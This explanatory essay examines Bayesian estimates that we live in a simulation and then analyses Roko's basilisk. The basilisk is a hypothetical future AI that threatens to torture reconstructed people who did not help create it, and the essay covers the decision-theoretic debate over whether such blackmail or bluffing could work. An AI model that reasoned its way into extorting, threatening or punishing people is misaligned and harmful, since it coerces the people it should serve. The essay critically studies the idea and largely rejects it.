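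The formula uses indifference in the factor (R − 1)/R as well as in the prior. The factor treats us as equally likely to be in any of the R realities, much as Bostrom does with people. The philosopher Adam Elga tried to derive a rule of this kind from thought experiments about people who can't tell which of several identical observers they are. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that the derivation is circular, because one step is justified only if the rule is already true. The rule could still be true, but Kipping's formula has to assume it.

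### A Bayesian argument for a much higher figure

Thomas also uses a Bayesian framework but concludes that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. He begins by supposing that we are in base reality, in which case what we know about computers and human behavior is evidence about the base level. If we are simulated, that knowledge may apply only to the simulation. He then estimates how many simulated people there will be for each original one.

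In his example, if we are in base reality, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each original. The expected ratio is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as this ratio, so here they are at least 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If "we are original and simulations exist" has a weight of 1, then "we are original and there are none" has a weight of 9, and "we are simulated" has a weight of 100, because simulated people outnumber original ones by 100 to 1 wherever simulations exist. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

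Kipping's formula with s = 10% and R = 101 gives only 9.9%. The two calculations differ because Thomas's 10% is the probability of simulations assuming that we are in base reality, while Kipping's is their probability before we assume anything about where we are.

Kipping's choice implies that, with an even prior and 1,000 realities, someone who learned for certain that they were in base reality would have to become 99.9% confident that nobody would ever run a simulation. This seems strange, because it is hard to see why being in base reality would be such strong evidence about future technology. One can avoid this implication by rejecting Kipping's claim that our existence is equally probable under both hypotheses. The self-indication assumption does this by treating a person's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. If every reality has the same population,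 applying this assumption to Kipping's even prior raises the probability of being simulated from 49.95% to 99.8%.

One problem with Thomas's method is that a remote possibility can dominate the result. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for each original gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that we are simulated. He also admits that he may have left out evidence we have. The universe appears to be vast and mostly lifeless, and simulators would need fewer resources to build a small inhabited region that only looked that way. If we know that the universe is vast, this is evidence that we aren't simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that we may only know how it appears.

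### Cannon's calculator

Readers can try their own numbers in the online calculator in Cannon's *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025, updated September 2026). The calculator applies Bostrom's formula to the fraction of civilizations that become "superhuman", the fraction of those that choose to create worlds and the number of worlds each creates.

One version adds Brian Eggleston's refinement that only civilizations before ours count, because our own descendants can't have created us. The user enters the probability that any existed. If the other inputs are 1%, 1% and a million, setting this probability to 0.1% lowers the result from 99% to 9%. Cannon's own versions fix it at 1, reasoning that physics is the same everywhere and we are probably typical. His most general version also counts terraformed planets and artificial universes, so its result is the probability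 that someone created our world, whether or not it is a simulation.

Cannon's calculation is part of what he calls the New God Argument, which also assumes that humanity will survive to become superhuman and will then probably create many worlds. He says he adopts these assumptions for practical reasons, because he thinks that actively trusting in such possibilities makes them more likely. That could be true of humanity's future, but our trust can't affect whether an earlier civilization created this world.

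Despite the word "Bayesian" in its title, the calculator takes a single value for each input and doesn't average over rival hypotheses. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that no civilization came before ours, and a 50% chance that earlier ones all matured and created 999 worlds each. The user enters 0.5 for the "odds" of earlier civilizations, 1 for each of the two fractions, and 999 for the number of worlds. The result is 499.5/500.5, or 99.8%. Calculating the probability separately for each case and then averaging, as Kipping does, gives 49.95%.

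## Chalmers and Carlsmith on what could make the simulation argument fail

Bostrom assumes that simulated people would be conscious and that advanced civilizations would have enough computing power to run them, so his formula for the share of minds that are simulated doesn't account for common doubts about either assumption. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers treats these doubts like the possibility that civilizations die out. He uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent large numbers of simulated people like us from existing, and concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably simulated. To estimate the probability that we are simulated, one then has to estimate how likely it is that there are no sim blockers.

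### Listing the blockers

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers names six main blockers:

1. Simulated beings can't be intelligent.
2. Simulated beings can't be conscious.
3. Simulations take too much computing power.
4. Civilizations die out before they create simulated people.
5. Civilizations choose not to create them.
6. Civilizations run simulations but avoid putting conscious people in them.

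Bostrom's first two alternatives roughly correspond to the fourth and fifth of these. Chalmers thinks it is fairly arbitrary to list those two in the conclusion while assuming the others are false.

He also mentions two less familiar blockers. Advanced civilizations might create even more unsimulated people with experiences like ours, for instance by restaging their history with living actors on other planets. Or we might be the only civilization of our kind and happen never to run any simulations. This second blocker is in one respect easier to believe than Bostrom's alternatives, because it requires only one civilization to run no simulations, rather than practically all of millions.

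Any one blocker is enough to stop the argument, so the chance that it fails can be high even if each blocker is unlikely. If each of the six has a 20% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are false, the chance that all six are false is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. That figure would be about 53% if each had a 10% chance of being true, and less than 2% if each had a 50% chance.

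The condition "given that the earlier ones are false" affects the probabilities here too. Ruling out the second blocker makes the sixth more likely, because civilizations have a moral reason not to create simulated people who would be conscious. Ruling out the third makes the fifth less likely, because simulations that need few resources won't put civilizations off by needing too many.

### Chalmers's estimate

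Chalmers prefers to sort the blockers into two groups. Either simulated people like us are impossible, or they are possible but few civilizations create them. His estimate of the probability that we are simulated is therefore roughly:

P(simulated) ≈ P(possible) × P(many are created given possible)

In *Reality+*, Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so", as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quotes it. Multiplying two 50% chances would give this figure, and so would multiplying 80% by 31%. Chalmers doesn't present it as a precise calculation. In remarks that NAB Amplify quotes from the magazine Philosophy Now, he said that he "wouldn't say it's 'likely'" that we are in a simulation, and that the 25% was speculation.

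The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) argued that we shouldn't take the possibility that we're simulated seriously. His main doubt is about consciousness, which he suspects depends on electrical oscillations in neurons. These oscillations involve ions moving across cell membranes. A computer could represent the oscillations without having any.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer do affect one another in patterns like those among neurons. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about whether consciousness requires only the pattern or also the biological material. Chalmers favors the pattern but accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility. He is less worried by Godfrey-Smith's question about how precisely a simulation must copy the timing of neurons, because brains are noisy. Any neuron could have fired a tiny fraction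 of a second later, and the person would still have behaved like a human.

Godfrey-Smith also asks why anyone would create so many simulations. Chalmers answers that people already run simulations for science, engineering and prediction, and that scientists who could simulate whole universes would want to see what happens under different physical laws. These are reasons to run some simulations, but they don't show that the inhabitants would need to be conscious.

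Chalmers then argues that even a skeptic should accept at least a 10% chance that conscious simulated people are possible and a 10% chance that civilizations create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most people like us are simulated, which he thinks is enough to take the idea seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts a 10% chance that such people are possible, in a broad sense, but questions whether anyone would make billions of them.

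### Would civilizations be too afraid?

Harris argues that civilizations would avoid running simulations for fear of being shut down themselves, which gives some support to the fifth blocker. One objection is that humans have tolerated other dangers to their survival, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris replies that those are largely problems of collective action, in which each country can gain by doing what harms everyone, whereas a civilization that refrains from running simulations reduces its own risk whatever others do. Discovering how to run simulations with few resources would not reassure it either, because the discovery might apply only to the computers inside its own simulated world.

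But this fear depends on thinking that one may be simulated. If a civilization became convinced that almost everyone refrains from running simulations, it should conclude that it is probably in base reality, where nobody can switch it off. It would then have much less reason to refrain. Harris cites the philosopher Preston Greene, who noticed that a civilization's inclination to run simulations and its probability of being in one affect each other this way. So fear may make simulations rarer, but it is hard to see how it could make nearly every civilization both confident that it is unsimulated and too frightened to simulate anyone. Harris concludes that the simulation argument gives us no substantial reason to believe we are simulated. That seems too strong, though his argument is a good reason to give the fifth blocker more weight.

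### Can physics rule out a simulation?

Someone might try to establish the third blocker by calculating that no computer in our universe could simulate a universe like ours. This would rule out complete simulations by our descendants, but not by someone in a larger universe with different laws. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation* (2022) assumes that outside simulators face the same computational limits as we do, so the paper's limits don't apply to a simulator whose physics differs from ours. Even with this assumption, the paper finds no contradiction in simulating a universe that doesn't include the computer running the simulation.

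In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers quotes an objection to Bostrom from the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote that the computing resources that matter are those of the simulators' universe, "about which you know essentially nothing". This objection counts equally against attempts to prove from our physics that we aren't simulated. Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, then any world that contains ours can too. This is correct, but it shows only that the simulators could run further simulations, not that they run many.

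An argument from computability could apply to a wider range of simulators. If some physical process followed no algorithm, no ordinary computer in any universe could reproduce it exactly, however powerful the computer was. But a universe with different physics might allow machines that can do more than ordinary computers. The simulation also needn't be exact, since Chalmers's argument requires only people like us in a world that looks like ours to them.

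Simulators could take many shortcuts. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers gives the example that if a bowl of ice melts while nobody is watching, the simulators might need to calculate only the temperature of the water a day later. A hurricane is riskier to simplify because it leaves traces that scientists could later analyze. Julian Togelius suggested to Chalmers that quantum mechanics might be evidence for a simulation. On some interpretations, things become definite only when someone is conscious of them, as one would expect if a program computed details on demand. Chalmers points out that the indefinite state may be no easier to simulate than the definite one.

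### Nobody else has these books

Even without any blockers, getting from "most people like us are simulated" to "we probably are" takes a further step. In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) examines this step with the example of an office worker watching television. The government announces that it will one day run exactly a billion simulations of its own history. It can run them only by leaving out distant stars and other details, but it assures viewers that the stars they see are real. Many historical details will also be lost, so no simulated person will have the same books on their shelf as the office worker.

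The office worker sees the books on the shelf. If the whole announcement is true, almost everyone with experiences of this general kind is simulated, but the office worker isn't, because only an unsimulated person has those books.

Our own position is similar. We base our picture of the world on what we observe, then add simulations that our descendants might run. Those simulations would contain people much like us, but presumably nobody with exactly our observations, and Bostrom concedes that even a detailed simulation of history would not copy anyone's experiences exactly. Someone who uses this picture to argue that we are simulated has to keep what it implies about future computers and discard what it implies about the stars and the books. Carlsmith calls this problem selective skepticism, a term he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

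The argument also seems to undermine its own evidence. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Bostrom's figures for computing power and gives a third of that credence, or 33%, to being simulated. Suppose the remaining 1% all goes to being simulated in a world where the figures are wrong. Their total credence in being simulated is then 34%, and 33/34 of that, or about 97%, goes to worlds where the figures are right. So if they assume they are simulated, they are almost certain about computers in a universe they have never observed.

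In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers replies that if our evidence about computing power is roughly right, the argument works, and if it is badly misleading, we are probably simulated anyway. Carlsmith doubts the second claim, because it isn't clear that being in a simulation is the most likely way for this evidence to mislead us.

### Carlsmith's second type of argument

Carlsmith calls arguments that rely on such figures Type 1 arguments. He thinks a better version, which he calls Type 2, doesn't need them. It starts with a simpler case in which ten people wake up in identical white rooms. Nine of them are simulated, and each of the ten has a different, randomly assigned number from 1 to 10 written on their hand. Someone who sees a 3 knows that nobody else has a 3, but should still be 90% confident of being simulated, because the unsimulated person was no more likely than anyone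 else to get that number.

Carlsmith thinks our particular experiences are like the 3. Nothing about the books on the office worker's shelf makes them more likely to belong to an unsimulated person. The unsimulated person may have these books while the billion simulated people in the same position have others, but for each of those billion people, it was equally likely beforehand that *they* would have these books and the unsimulated person would have others. The announcement doesn't help, because the simulated governments make the same announcement, which is false in their case.

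This gives a limit on what anyone can believe. If there are R simulated people for each unsimulated one, then:

Cr(I am unsimulated and the ratio is R) = Cr(the ratio is R) / (R + 1)

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 999,999 to one can therefore give only a one-in-five-million chance to both living in such a world and being unsimulated. This limit holds whatever they think about the power of future computers.

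Carlsmith supports this with another thought experiment. A scientist is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the scientist's current experiences, including that of being about to press the button. Carlsmith says that in this position he would feel uncomfortable assuming he was the original. Suppose the scanner used to make the copies has a small flaw, so that the simulated people see different random specks of light in their visual field. The scientist could reason, "I see this speck, and none of them will, so I must be the original." But it would be strange if the scientist became much less confident of this after reading a note that someone had fixed the scanner. If specks of light don't settle whether the scientist is the original, it is hard to see why books would.

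Some philosophers would reply that a person who sees a real star has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if the two have the same experiences. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers answers with a case in which nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms. A visitor who knows this and sees a real zebra should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram, because knowing how common the holograms are outweighs the evidence of seeing the zebra.

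The Type 2 argument also has a consequence that Carlsmith finds counterintuitive. Suppose the government announces that it will simulate only squid people with tentacles. Carlsmith suspects that people with human hands still couldn't be sure they are unsimulated. Before looking at the evidence, he sees no reason to think that humans simulating squids is more likely than, say, lions simulating humans who wrongly expect to simulate squids. He would like to distinguish the squid case from the bookshelf case, but he hasn't found a way to do so.

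The squid case shows how much the argument depends on the prior probabilities of imagined worlds. Equal probabilities seem natural in the bookshelf case, where the worlds are almost the same, but the worlds in the lion case are very different, and treating them as equally likely brings back the usual problems with the principle of indifference. One could reasonably trust the argument less in the lion case, although this doesn't tell us exactly where to stop trusting it.

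### What credence does this leave?

The argument rules out a combination of beliefs, but it doesn't tell us which belief to give up. On the question of where our credences should end up, Carlsmith writes "I really don't know." He considers someone who has always assumed they aren't simulated, but who is 99% confident in Bostrom's computing figures and gives a 20% chance to most people like us being simulated. He describes several ways in which this person could revise their credences:

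| What the person tries to preserve | Credence in being simulated | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Their 20% credence that most people like us are simulated | About 20% | They are nearly certain about computers in the simulators' world |
| Their confidence that they aren't simulated | About 0% | They reject a plausible future just to avoid the conclusion |
| Their ignorance about the simulators' world | About 36% | The amount of credence they move is arbitrary |
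| Their 20% credence that simulations are common if they are unsimulated | About 100% | They give up almost all credence in being unsimulated |

The person gets 36% by keeping 80% of their credence distributed as in the first row, which contributes 16 percentage points, and giving the other 20% to being simulated in a world where the computing figures are wrong.

The last row is Thomas's argument that we are almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith replies that the person needn't keep this 20% once they have understood the simulation argument. They could move only the credence they had given to being unsimulated in a world full of simulations, shifting nearly all of it to being simulated. Kipping's formula has the same effect. With either approach, learning that one is in base reality becomes strong evidence against simulations. Carlsmith finds this odd too, but less odd than being near-certain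 that one is simulated.

In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith says that he finds the argument forceful but that his gut still disbelieves it. He also gives two reasons to hesitate. First, the universe may be infinite. Someone in one of ten rooms can give each room a 10% chance, but someone in one of infinitely many rooms can't give each the same positive chance, because the total would exceed 100%. Second, a similar argument suggests that we are Boltzmann brains, and Carlsmith is sure that he isn't one. He notes, though, that nearly all Boltzmann brains are about to disintegrate, while nothing similar follows from being simulated.

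In the same interview, Carlsmith disputed that the classic argument gives famous people more reason to think they are simulated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody runs simulations and a 50% chance that our descendants run a thousand simulations of everyone alive today. An ordinary person's credence in being simulated should be 49.95%. If our descendants would also run a million extra simulations of one celebrity, the celebrity's credence should be 49.99995%. Fame can't raise that credence above 50% unless being famous is also evidence that simulations exist.

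### Small credences

Schwitzgebel puts the probability that we live in a simulation at about 0.1% to 1%, at least 25 times lower than Chalmers does. Harris notes that Schwitzgebel still thinks the possibility is worth taking into account for practical purposes. It might matter partly because our existence, and that of many people we care about, could depend on things we can't assess or control.

Schwitzgebel also thinks a simulation might be very small. In an example that Chalmers quotes, only one city exists. Anyone who looks past its edge sees a false screen, and anyone who leaves disappears and later returns with false memories of a trip. Chalmers objects that something would have to generate those memories. If someone came back to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco and then phoned people there, San Francisco and its inhabitants would have to be simulated in detail too. He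 grants that we can't always rule out a tiny simulation, such as one containing a person just waking up, but he thinks it would have to grow very quickly once that person began to remember things and talk to people.

The size of the simulation also affects how low a prior it deserves. Schwarz bases his low prior partly on the idea that our senses would radically deceive us in many simulations, but he acknowledges Chalmers's view that most of our everyday beliefs could be true in a simulation. On this view, a simulated table is a real table made of computation. If Chalmers is right, Schwarz's reason for a low prior applies much more to small simulations, where distant friends don't exist, than to large ones.

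How a person should act depends on the stakes as well as on their credence that they are simulated. Carlsmith thinks that, from an impartial point of view, it is reasonable as a first approximation to act as if we aren't simulated, because unsimulated people early in history could affect a far larger future. If a choice would affect a million times as many people when made by an unsimulated person, someone 99% confident of being simulated should still base it mainly on the 1% chance that they aren't.

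## Roko's basilisk as a chain of conditions

The best-known argument that a future AI might single out particular people for punishment comes from a July 2010 post by a user called Roko on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Like the simulation argument, the usual form of Roko's argument relies on the idea that a powerful computer could recreate people who lived before it. It also requires the AI to have a reason to punish them, and most of the disagreement is about whether it would have one.

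### What Roko argued

Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want on reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned that such an AI would do so much good that it would want people to create it as soon as possible. So it might commit itself to punishing everyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them, because people who expected this would give more. Roko thought the AI would particularly target those who had thought about the argument, because they were best able to predict what it would do. The argument therefore seemed to endanger anyone who read it, so people named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

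Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many later accounts reverse this and present the argument as an appeal for donations. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Bensinger recalls that when another user told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

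Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Outsiders took the ban to mean that LessWrong's users believed the argument, although LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reports that commenters had broadly rejected it. Yudkowsky explained afterwards that he hadn't believed it either. He had worried that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. The ban made the idea famous, and he later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

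In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler discusses how much the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments. In those arguments, believers usually take God's reasons for punishing people as given, whereas Roko tried to derive the AI's reasons from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose.

### Seven conditions

Later versions often drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent and suppose only that it wants to exist. For such an AI to punish a particular person, all the conditions in the table below must hold. The two columns of numbers are illustrative probabilities for two imaginary people, and nobody has proposed them as estimates. Each number is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

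| Condition | Undecided person | Skeptical person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligent AI | 80% | 80% |
| It cares about who helped to create it | 10% | 10% |
| It can reconstruct a given person from the past | 20% | 20% |
| The reconstruction is you, or matters to you | 50% | 50% |
| The prospect of punishment could affect what you do now | 20% | 1% |
| The AI gains by carrying the threat out | 50% | 0.1% |
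| It picks you | 10% | 10% |
| **All seven** | **1 in 12,500** | **1 in 125 million** |

The two people disagree only about the two conditions that concern incentives, but their results differ by a factor of 10,000. If both became certain of the other five conditions, the undecided person's result would rise to 10%, while the skeptic's would still be only one in 100,000. Changing the technological conditions makes less difference. Someone who is still alive when the AI arrives needs no reconstruction, so the 20% and the 50% in the middle of the table become 100%, which raises both results tenfold.

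The probabilities for the incentive conditions also mean something different from the others. The probability that engineers will build a certain kind of machine might be estimated from how often they succeed. But when the undecided person gives 50% to "the AI gains by carrying the threat out", they mean that they can't tell whether an argument is sound, not that half of all such AIs would gain. Many AIs might have this reason to punish people if the argument is sound, but practically none would if it isn't.

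The skeptic's 0.1% is therefore mostly the chance that the skeptic has made a mistake. To be well calibrated, they would have to be wrong about only one in a thousand of the arguments they reject with equal confidence. Few people have kept a record that could confirm this, so the last few zeros in "1 in 125 million" have little support.

### Why punish anyone afterwards?

An ordinary threat is worth carrying out if other people are watching, since a shopkeeper who prosecutes one thief may deter the next. But by the time the AI exists, everyone has already either helped to create it or not. Punishing those who didn't would use up resources and couldn't change what they did. An AI that followed causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, would choose between actions by looking at what each would cause, so it would have no reason to carry out Roko's threat.

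The AI might still want to frighten people alive at the same time as it. But it could threaten them directly over what they were doing then, and wouldn't need to punish anyone for what they did before it existed.

This would settle the matter if every rational agent followed causal decision theory, but some philosophers and AI researchers think it is the wrong theory to follow when agents can predict one another. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other player defects, so a player who follows causal decision theory always defects.

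If the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory partly to avoid this. An agent who follows it reasons as if choosing for everyone who runs the same decision process. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a later theory of the same kind, compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the universe that give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other.

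Such theories can give an agent a reason to accept a loss after it has already received the benefit. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, to be paid in town. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller will pay. Once in town, a traveller who follows causal decision theory has nothing to gain by paying, so they keep the money. The driver will almost certainly foresee this and leave them behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1 million, travellers who would pay lose about $11,000 on average, and those who wouldn't lose $990,000.

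Like the traveller in town, Roko's AI would already have received the benefit from people, in its case its own existence, and would have to decide whether to do what they predicted even though that would leave it worse off. An agent that can be relied on to keep a promise that is no longer useful to it might also be relied on to carry out a threat. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who lives first, and Bob, a program that someone will run later. Bob will treat Alice well if she leaves him money and badly if she doesn't. If Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay him before he exists.

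### Why ignoring the threat removes the motive

The same reasoning gives Alice a way out, because Bob's threat is useful to him only if she would respond to it. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. The blackmailer has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

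A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million, and this is why the blackmailer chooses them. If she never makes mistakes, someone who would refuse never receives a threat. Suppose instead that she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000, so refusing is still slightly better. Paying becomes better when the error rate rises above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which its agent would pay. This seems to be a slip for 0.11%, because a refuser would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%.)

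The more harm the blackmailer threatens, the lower her error rate has to be for refusing to be the better choice. If the harm is a billion times as bad as paying, she has to make fewer than one mistake in a billion. This requirement looks like a serious problem when the threat is torture, but Roko's AI, unlike the blackmailer, could check who had ignored the threat before punishing anyone. It would know that the threat had failed on those people, so any punishment wouldn't be the result of a bad prediction.

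Some people worry that they needed to decide to refuse before they heard of the idea. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a related problem, retro blackmail, in which the blackmailer predicts a machine's behavior from its original program. A machine that follows causal decision theory won't rewrite itself to refuse such demands. But an agent that follows functional decision theory needs no earlier vow. It refuses when the demand arrives, and anyone who could predict it well would have foreseen this.

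In a 2010 comment, Yudkowsky stated the policy of accepting trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all blackmail. In 2014 he gave another objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's resolve. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment and help it, without its having to use resources on punishing them. It has a reason to carry out the threat only if people can tell a real threat from a bluff. Alice can do this because she has read Bob's code. Someone who imagines an AI that nobody has designed can't, so their fear doesn't depend on whether that AI eventually punishes anyone, and the AI gains no extra help from them by doing so.

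Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post about threats that work through prediction alone, the author similarly would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to model such an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it.

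A separate wiki article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, quotes Yudkowsky as giving "probability ~0" to a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped create it. He added that he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to do this. His estimate applies only to friendly AIs, but his objection about bluffing also applies to unfriendly ones.

### Is the matter settled?

Nobody has proved that ignoring threats is always the best policy. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2010 that a proof would need a better-developed version of his theory. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally solved the problem, but nobody has shown that agents who follow these theories would give in to blackmail either.

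One reason for doubt is that if the target can adopt a rule of refusing no matter what the threatener does, the threatener can adopt a rule of punishing refusal no matter what the target does. As in a game of chicken, each wants the other to give way, and both lose if neither does. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* discusses agents that choose a policy before they learn what others will do. An agent that lets its later actions depend on what it learns can respond better in some situations, but others can exploit it. When an agent should do this depends on its beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

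One person's refusal to give in may offer little protection, because the AI might not tailor its threat to individuals. If enough people would give in, it might adopt a general policy of punishing everyone who didn't help, including those who had firmly resolved to ignore it.

These are good objections to the claim that refusing always works, but they don't answer Yudkowsky's point about bluffing. An AI that threatens everyone still needs some people whose help depends on whether it will punish anyone. People who help because an internet story frightened them aren't responding to the AI's actual policy, which they can't observe.

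Those who still think the argument might work reply that a rough idea of the AI could be enough. We can predict that a strong chess program will usually value its queen above a pawn, even if we can't predict its moves. But we can predict this because we know the rules of chess and can see that a queen is more useful. People disagree about whether punishment would be useful to the basilisk, and a rough idea of a superintelligent AI doesn't settle that.

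A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats probably don't work between AIs and humans, but worries that once AIs exist, two of them might know enough about each other to make credible threats. This is a reason to study the problem, but it gives little evidence about whether an AI would punish someone alive today for failing to help create it.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

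Even if the AI had a motive, people might wonder why they should care about a copy that it makes after their death. Some would regard the copy as themselves, and others would care about it as they would about a stranger. They might also already be the copy. Elga examined this possibility with a thought experiment in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

In a thought experiment by Elga, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a moon base when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The message says that the force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, with exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. The force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the force never lies. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should have 50% credence that he is the duplicate, and that he should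 surrender.

To defend the 50%, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate wake up with the same experiences. The person who wakes should give heads a credence of 10%, and finding out that he is Al shouldn't change this. Elga's controversial claim is that it should also stay at 10% if he learns "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate". All three conditions hold only if he divides his credence like this:

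| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| I am Al | 5% | 45% |
| I am the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

He therefore has 50% credence that he is Al. To support the controversial claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. The person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin that Al didn't know the night before. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo find that this step is circular, which undermines the derivation. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, roughly in Knight's sense of those terms, and lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases.

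Elga's rule applies only among people in the same world who have indistinguishable experiences, and he calls it absurd to extend it to merely possible copies. So even if he is right, the rule doesn't give readers of Roko's argument a 50% chance of being copies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI ever creates a perfect copy of their present experience. If they average over the cases where the AI does and doesn't create one, as Kipping does, their credence in being that copy is 0.5%. If the AI would create a thousand copies, their credence in being one of them is just under 1%.

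Dr. Evil also has much better reason to believe the threat, because Elga stipulates that the force always tells the truth. Without that stipulation, he could doubt that the force would torture the duplicate once the ten minutes were up, since it would gain nothing by doing so. A future AI would likewise gain nothing by punishing people for what they had already done, and we have no guarantee that it would tell the truth.

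### Threats in opposite directions

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by creating hundreds of brains with experiences just like his and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The defense force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

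The basilisk has the same problem. If one possible AI would punish people for not helping to create it, another might punish people for helping. It might be a rival that their help had made less likely to exist, or it might want to discourage people from giving in to threats. Let p be the probability that an AI punishes someone if they don't help, and q the probability that an AI punishes them if they do. If both punishments cause the same harm H, and helping costs c, then:

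expected benefit of helping = (p − q) × H − c

Suppose the probability p of being punished for not helping is three in a billion, and the probability q of being punished for helping is two in a billion. Helping then lowers the probability of punishment by one in a billion, whereas someone who considered only Roko's AI would calculate a reduction of three in a billion. If p and q are equal, helping takes time or money and has no expected benefit. If q is larger, helping makes punishment more likely.

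Cancellation defeats the threat's purpose by removing the reason to obey it, but it doesn't make punishment any less likely. If p and q are both three in a billion, the person has a three-in-a-billion chance of being punished whatever they do.

The probabilities p and q are unlikely to be exactly equal, but we have little evidence about which is larger. Some people expect them to differ because far more people have heard of Roko's AI than of any rival, and because its motive is simpler. However, an imagined AI's fame is little evidence of which AIs people will build, and most people have no idea which of their actions would make one superintelligent AI more likely than another. Whether a tiny difference between p and q could still matter if the harm were large enough depends on how we should treat very small probabilities in general.

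### What LessWrong's readers thought

In 2016, the organizers of a survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers included a set of questions about the basilisk, partly to replace speculation about what the community believed. The survey had 3,083 respondents, though fewer answered these questions. About 73% of those who were asked said they knew what the thought experiment was. When the survey asked whether Roko's argument was correct, they answered:

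| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The 5.1% figure may be too high. It is close to the share of people who give joke or careless answers in many surveys, and eight of the 75 had said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. It could also be too low, because believers may have skipped the questions or pretended not to know the argument. Only eight people refused to say whether they had heard of it but answered the next part of the survey, so skipping was probably rare. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of LessWrong's readers.

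Only about half of those who called the argument correct considered such thought experiments dangerous for reasons of decision theory. Among all respondents, 53.4% didn't think they were dangerous at all. The most common worry, held by 16.7%, was that they made everyone involved look foolish.

Of those who answered, 20.6% had felt anxious about the basilisk at least once, but more than half of these said it was only because they worried about everything. The question counted even a second of anxiety. On a separate question about the longest time spent worrying about it, about 800 people reported some worry. Of these, 88% had never worried for longer than about an hour, while five people had worried for more than a year. When asked whether they were worrying about it now, 94.5% of respondents said no.

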